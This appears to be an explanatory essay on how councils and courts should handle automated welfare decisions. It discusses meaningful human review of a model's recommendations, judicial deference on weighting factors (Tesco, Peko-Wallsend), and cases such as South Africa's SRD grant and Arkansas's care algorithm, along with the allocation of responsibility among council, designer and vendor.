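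These studies suggest that people can improve on a system when they have information it lacks, but that they may also introduce their own prejudices. A council clerk who sees only a model's summary of the file has little chance to add anything. A language model also produces fluent reasons for its recommendation, which may make the recommendation harder to reject than a score from 1 to 10.

### What an official needs to reweigh a case

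An official should see the decision factors before the recommendation. The official could read the applicant's letter and medical evidence, note whether need or health should prevail, and record a provisional result. The screen would show the model's recommendation only after that. If the official then changes their mind, both results should stay on record. This takes longer, but an official who sees "refuse" first may read the file looking for reasons to refuse.

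The official also needs the original documents, because the model's summary may leave out the two orphaned grandchildren. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to preserve human control but weaken it in practice. Its remedies include access to primary evidence and a minimum amount of time for review.

The more files officials must read, the less time they have for each one. Suppose 5,000 people apply, the range test shows that the weights matter in 1,000 cases, and officials have 500 hours in total.

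| Plan | Each of the 4,000 clear files | Each of the 1,000 files that depend on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Doubtful files only | None | 30 minutes |
| Mixed | 2 minutes | 22 minutes |

Reading only the doubtful files gives officials the most time where their judgement matters most. But under the ICO's draft, the other 4,000 decisions would be solely automated, so a British council would have to satisfy Article 22B and provide the safeguards. Under the mixed plan, an official looks at every file, but two minutes may be too short to count as meaningful involvement.

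Officials must also have the authority to override the system's recommendation. The Australian government took this authority away from aged care assessors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that officials need to know they have this authority, and that their training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong. Overriding the system should not harm their careers, but it might if managers judge them by how many files they close.

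Small burdens can have the same effect. If agreeing takes one click but disagreeing takes a page of reasons and a supervisor's signature, an official with 20 files left at four o'clock will be tempted to agree. The council could instead ask for two sentences of reasons whether the official agrees or disagrees.

### Checking whether the official decides

A reviewer will probably look first at the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six American systems, uses this rate to judge whether human oversight is merely nominal. But a low rate alone proves nothing, because officials who think for themselves will often agree with a good system. Even the same rate can describe very different work, as this invented example of two officials shows:

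| | Official P | Official Q |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides in 900 clear files | 0 | 27 |
| Overrides in 100 files that depend on the weights | 30 | 3 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Typical time on a clear file | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Typical time on a file that depends on the weights | 25 minutes | 2 minutes |

P seems to be reweighing the factors where the weights matter. Q might be responding to letters that raise something new, but the short times make that doubtful. The reviewer would have to read Q's reasons to find out. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the rates, and warns that frequent corrections do not necessarily show good oversight. The Kentucky findings are also a reason to compare overrides between groups of applicants.

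The time an official keeps a file open is better evidence of a poor review than of a careful one. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word file takes 12 minutes to read, so an official who closes such files in 90 seconds has not read them properly. An official who keeps a file open for 40 minutes may have been away from their desk.

A council whose officials almost never override the model should have other evidence ready that they use their own judgment, because in *SCHUFA* the near-automatic refusals helped to show that the bank relied strongly on the score. The council could, for example, give other officials a sample of the same files without the recommendations. Officials who see the recommendations might match the model 99 per cent of the time. That is not very worrying if the other officials match it 97 per cent of the time, but if they match it only 80 per cent of the time, the recommendations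 are probably changing about 19 results in every 100.

The council can also adapt the admissions experiment, which does not require anyone to know the right answer. Repeated runs of A's file produced both results, so the council already has genuine recommendations to grant and to refuse. In a training exercise, it could give all its officials A's file, half with the recommendation to grant and half with the recommendation to refuse. Suppose 80 per cent of those who see "grant" award the money, and 30 per cent of those who see "refuse" do. The difference is 50 percentage points, so the recommendation decided the case for about half the officials. If officials were weighing A's need against A's health for themselves, the difference would be close to zero.

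## Reviewing the weights and assigning responsibility

Suppose the terminally ill applicant takes the council to court because it gave his illness too little weight. The judge will probably say that weight is a matter for the council. English and Australian courts have taken that position for decades, but they developed it for decisions in which a person weighed the factors.

### The rule that weight is for the decision-maker

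In the leading English case, *Tesco Stores v Environment Secretary* (1995), Tesco and a rival developer, Tarmac, each wanted permission for a superstore in Witney, a congested town in Oxfordshire. Tesco offered £6.6 million to pay for a new road. The Environment Secretary thought the offer out of proportion to the traffic a store would add, gave it little or no weight, and preferred Tarmac's site, which was marginally more suitable. The House of Lords upheld the decision.

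Lord Hoffmann explained that courts decide whether a consideration is relevant, because that is a question of law, but leave its weight to the authority. An authority may even give a relevant consideration no weight, as long as it has rational grounds. The authority acts unlawfully if it ignores the consideration because it forgot about it or wrongly thought the law ruled it out. Otherwise a court will intervene only if the weighing was irrational, and a judge's disagreement with the balance is far from enough to show that.

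The Australian rule comes from *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd*, a 1986 High Court case about Aboriginal land in the Northern Territory. Justice Mason held that the decision-maker generally determines how much weight to give each factor, unless the statute indicates otherwise. He allowed an exception where the decision-maker gives excessive weight to a minor factor or no weight to an important one. Even then, he preferred to ask whether any reasonable person could have made the decision, and he warned that judges who correct weights too readily end up deciding the merits.

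Weight therefore becomes relevant again as part of reasonableness, at least when the balance is extreme. In *What Makes an Administrative Decision Unreasonable?*, Dindjer regards this as only the beginning of an explanation, because weight could affect reasonableness in many ways.

The law sometimes settles how much a factor counts. Crown Law's *Q16*, a New Zealand government guide, cites an immigration case in which the court treated a child's best interests as a "primary" consideration. It adds that a public body's statements or usual practice can create a legitimate expectation that it will give something a specific weight. In 1994 a New Zealand court overturned a Commerce Commission decision that had given too little weight to assurances a milling company had relied on. An applicant could try a similar argument against a council that published a weight of 0.3 for health but used a system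 that behaved as if the weight were 0.1.

### When no official did the weighing

Judges leave the choice of weights to officials partly because officials know their field better and partly because voters can hold somebody responsible for the result. Lord Hoffmann contrasted England with the United States, where an authority that demands money from a developer must show that the sum is proportionate to the need the development creates. No English court would examine a planning decision that closely. He acknowledged that this might reduce transparency, and thought a system that relies on political responsibility has to accept that.

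Both reasons apply to the points table if councillors debated and adopted it, but they are much weaker if a language model weighs the factors anew for each applicant. Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that American courts accept the power of government agencies largely because agencies have expertise and can adapt to circumstances. An agency that automates its work with a system it does not understand gives up both its expertise and its ability to adapt. If the council cannot tell the court how much illness counted, it has no judgement about illness for the court to respect.

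Courts still have a good case for restraint. A judge has no special knowledge of how illness should be weighed against poverty, and the legislature gave that decision to the council. If a court decided that health deserved a weight of 0.4, it would be making policy for every applicant. The council also remains politically responsible for buying the model. And if judges reviewed software more strictly than clerks' decisions, councils might go back to using clerks whose weights nobody has written down or tested.

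These arguments are good reasons for a court not to choose the weight itself, but not for it to accept a weight that nobody chose. Under Lord Hoffmann's requirement of rational grounds, the court can leave the amount of weight to the council but insist that the council had a reason for it. If tests show that the model gave health no weight, the council needs to explain why illness should not count, and it is not enough to say that the model happened to work that way.

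How far a court should defer to the council then depends on the council's evidence. If the council can produce the minutes of a debate, or notes an official made on the file before the refusal, the court should give it the usual latitude, even if its software is complicated.

An official's signature may not be enough to make a decision lawful. In *Peko-Wallsend*, a mining company had given vague evidence about where its uranium deposit lay, and the official report on the land claim got the location wrong. The company corrected the mistake in letters to two ministers. A third minister then approved the land grant after reading a departmental summary that left out the deposit and the correction, and the High Court ruled against him. A digest of the case, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others*, quotes the reasoning that a minister may rely on a summary,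 but one who relies on it entirely has not considered any material fact that it omits. An official who reads only a model's summary also risks failing to consider a material fact.

### Four errors in weighing

German planning law has a more precise test than irrationality. When a German town draws up a land-use plan, it must weigh public and private interests fairly against one another. Since 1969 the Federal Administrative Court has checked this weighing for four errors:

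- the town did not weigh the interests at all
- it left out an interest that it should have considered
- it misjudged the importance of an interest
- it struck a balance out of proportion to the importance of the interests

A town that avoids these errors is free to prefer one interest to another. The court devised the test for plans, so a judge would not apply it directly to a hardship grant, but a council or its auditor can still use it.

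The council has not weighed the factors if it tells a language model to balance them and then issues whatever the model produces. Even with a points table that gives exact weights, the council has not weighed the factors if 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 were the vendor's default settings and no councillor discussed them.

The one-factor tests can show whether a language model leaves out a factor. If raising health from 3 to 10 does not change the grant rate in any test file, the model is ignoring health. The points table leaves out the two orphaned grandchildren, who are clearly relevant to need.

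South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, a monthly payment to people who cannot support themselves, is a real example of a misjudged factor. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the automated checks could treat any bank deposit as income, including a temporary loan or money received on someone else's behalf. Income was relevant, but a deposit is not always income. The council would make a similar mistake if it gave the same 10 for health to a dying man and to someone with a severe but stable illness.

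Disproportion is easiest to see in the varying-weight formula. The terminally ill applicant gets only 1.2 points for his illness, as much as he would get from a need score 1.5 points higher. The councillors would have to explain why the whole range of illness is worth so little. Under the points table, the same illness adds 3 points, as much as 6 points of need, which is far easier to defend.

An applicant who can choose between these arguments should be wary of relying on disproportion alone, because the judge would then have to compare illness with poverty. Whether a minute is missing or a letter went unread is a question of fact, and a judge can rule on it without deciding how much illness should count.

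### One refusal or the whole system

An applicant seeking judicial review of a single refusal needs evidence of how the system weighed his case, and the council holds most of it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, cite a register of at least 55 automated systems that the British government has used, and argue that neither Parliament nor the courts are well equipped to examine them. People often learn about a system only after it has gone wrong. They propose compulsory impact assessments before a public body deploys or buys a system. They would also add algorithm audits to the duty of candour, which requires public bodies to be open with the court in judicial review. For the hardship grant, such an audit could include the results of changing one factor at a time, so that the judge would not have to rely on the model's explanation.

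Merits review suits the terminally ill applicant better, because his real complaint is that his illness should have counted for more. Louise Verboeket and Jacobine van den Brink explain in the Dutch answer, alongside Zußner's, that people in the Netherlands who object to an automated decision are entitled to have the authority fully reconsider it. Dutch law assumes that only humans can do this. Human reviewers may also depart from policy in exceptional circumstances, and a terminal illness might well qualify.

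But a review achieves little if the reviewer can consider only the data the software used. South Africa's regulations barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal, so someone whose loan had been counted as income could not use the appeal to prove that it was a loan. In court, the government's lawyers conceded that the process was too narrow. Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, thought the appeal should allow further evidence and lead to a completely fresh decision.

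Individual challenges may also leave the system in place. According to the German answer alongside Zußner, a teacher sent to the wrong school by an unlawful algorithm can contest only his own appointment and that of the rival who got the post he wanted. He cannot overturn the other appointments the algorithm made, though a challenge to the whole system could.

Arkansas faced challenges of this kind after 2016, when its Department of Human Services, hoping to save money, replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people's home-care needs with an algorithm. The algorithm reduced one amputee's care because the person had "no foot problems", and Calo and Citron report that it harmed nearly half of the state's recipients. Some severely disabled people went for hours without food, medicine or help to use the toilet.

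In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the algorithm worked. They had missed errors that the claimants found, and often lacked the expertise to find them. The algorithm's designers and the software vendors could not or would not explain it either. Calo and Citron write that a federal court then barred the department from using the system, although the rulings they cite for the case are from Arkansas state courts in 2017 and 2018.

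For judicial restraint, the testimony matters more than which court ruled. A judge who defers to an agency's expertise assumes that the agency has that expertise, but in Arkansas the claimants understood the system's mistakes better than the department did. The ruling applied only in Arkansas, and according to Calo and Citron, New York was still using the same algorithm in 2020.

The South African case was much larger. In April 2022, new regulations restricted applications to an online form and cut the monthly income limit from R595 to R350. They also gave the bank check decisive weight when bank records and government databases disagreed about an applicant's means. Applications fell from more than 15.8 million in March to just over 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million.

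About 69 per cent of applications succeeded in both months, so most of the fall in approvals seems to have come from fewer people applying. The online form and the lower income limit may have deterred some people from applying. Those figures do not show that the automated checks had become much harsher. The people who applied in April may also have differed from those in the other month, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the bank check.

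Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the scheme in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria held several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It also ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit and progressively increase the grant.

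The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it warned that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills. Roberts (2026) reports that the applicants called figures for the whole scheme a "massive red flag". *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November. Lawyers who cite the High Court's ruling should therefore mention that the appeal is pending.

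The case also shows how slow a challenge to a whole system can be. More than three years after it began, about 8 million people were receiving the grant, and the government had put its plans for a permanent replacement on hold until the court ruled. A dying man cannot wait that long and needs a quick merits review, while a patients' charity would be better placed to challenge the formula for everyone.

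### Sending the case back

When a court finds a decision unlawful, it usually sets it aside and tells the authority to decide again. This remedy works well if an official reconsiders the case, but a points table will multiply the same scores by the same weights and again give the terminally ill applicant 5.8.

A language model might give him a different answer for no good reason. Suppose it grants his unchanged file in 30 runs out of 100. If he wins in court and the council simply runs the model again, he has a 30 per cent chance of a grant. If he won three times and the council did the same each time, his chance of getting at least one "grant" would be:

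1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

His case and the council's reasons would be the same each time, so each victory would only have given him another chance at a random result. The result might also change because the vendor had updated the model in the meantime, and he would not know whether the council had corrected the fault.

The court should therefore specify in its order what has to change. If nobody weighed the factors, an official or the councillors must do so before the council decides again. If the system left out the grandchildren, someone must consider the letter. If an illness was misjudged, it needs a new score, and if the formula is disproportionate, it needs new weights. In the German teacher's case, the court would probably order a new decision without the unlawful algorithm. It would order the ministry to give him a particular post only if no other lawful choice remained.

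The South African applicants asked for a more demanding order as an alternative to striking down the bank check. The agency would have had six months to report on how it would correct the faults, including its treatment of people whose income varies. The applicants could then have replied. Until the court was satisfied, the agency would have had to disregard the bank check. An order like this would suit a council that says it can repair its model, because the council would have to prove that the repair works before using the model on anyone else.

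The council may argue that its mistake made no difference. Justice Mason accepted in *Peko-Wallsend* that a decision can stand if the factor left out was too insignificant to affect it. The council could add the missing letter to the file, run the model 100 times and show that the grant rate stays at 30 per cent. This is fair evidence if the complaint is that a fact was left out. It does not answer the complaint that nobody at the council weighed the case, because it only shows again how the model weighs the factors.

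If someone successfully challenges the weights, the council also has to decide what to do about everyone else who was scored with them. If it has saved all the scores, it can recalculate each total with the new weights within minutes and find out who would now pass. If the council instead used a language model that proves faulty, officials may have to reopen every refusal.

Another problem is that wrong decisions are hard to reverse when applicants compete for money. A German court can annul the appointment of the teacher's rival, but recovering a hardship payment from someone who has already spent it on rent would be cruel. A council should therefore keep some of the fund in reserve for people who win their challenges.

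### Who answers for the weights

In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue that American agencies make policy when they buy machine-learning systems but treat the purchase like an order for equipment. The policy choices are what the system should maximise, which outcome it should predict, what kind of model it uses, which data it learns from and how staff work with it. The vendor usually makes these choices, often without the agency's knowledge, and the public has no say in them.

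Their evidence includes a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied its algorithms, including the weight of each factor, together with substantial detail about how it had developed them. Most of the agencies had no record of which problems their models were supposed to solve. Some may have held more than they released, but an agency that cannot find a record of its model's purpose is unlikely to have considered the weights.

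The law on public purchasing does little to correct this. It aims at a fair price and fair competition, and generally lets only losing bidders challenge a contract. A refused applicant could not use it to challenge the weight given to illness, though a rival software company could challenge how the council chose its vendor. Mulligan and Bamberger would instead apply administrative law to the purchase, with expert advice, public participation and recorded reasons. They also recommend "contestable design", which exposes the settings that embody value judgements and lets people revise them as the system develops.

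This would take time and money, and a small council may lack the experts or the bargaining power to insist on it. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are not best placed to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it, and called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The government had two months to respond.

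The committee's principle does not make the vendor responsible for everything. A vendor is best able to prevent unannounced updates, false claims about testing and unstable results that it knows about. The council is best able to decide how much illness should count, and the legislature gave it that job. It should not be able to escape a challenge to the weight of health by producing a contract in which the vendor accepts liability. The responsibilities could be divided like this:

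| Who | What they should answer for | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Which factors count, and any permission for software to balance them | The statute |
| Council | The weights, or the choice to leave them to a model | Minutes, policies and test results |
| Designer | Building what the council adopted, and reporting any gap in its instructions | Specification and change log |
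| Vendor | Accurate claims about the system, and notice of updates | Contract and version history |
| Signing official | Reading the file and considering whether to depart from the result | Notes on the file |

The designer's duty to report gaps matters because programmers otherwise fill them themselves. Colorado's benefits system contained more than 900 rules that had never gone through public consultation, according to earlier research by Citron. It ended the Medicaid cover of breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. A programmer who finds that the hardship statute gives no weight for health should ask the council for one and keep a record of the answer.

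The designer and the vendor may be the same company, or the council may employ the designer itself. In either case, the contract or job description should assign each task to someone. The vendor's contract should require it to announce every update, keep the old version available for disputed cases and help the council explain a decision in court. Arkansas learned during a trial that it could not count on such help.

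Suppose the vendor replaces the model in August without telling anyone, and the new version gives past compliance so much weight that the council refuses a dying man. The council must answer to him, because it held the statutory power and issued the refusal. It can claim its costs from the vendor if the contract required notice. If the vendor had instead given notice and the council had not repeated its tests, the council itself would be at fault.

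The official who signed the refusal, by contrast, may have done nothing wrong if she read the medical evidence and relied in good faith on what the council had told her about the model. The refusal can still be unlawful, as the land grant in *Peko-Wallsend* was, even though the minister knew nothing of the correction. Disciplining her for it would punish the person with the least control over the model and give other officials good reason not to report results that look wrong.
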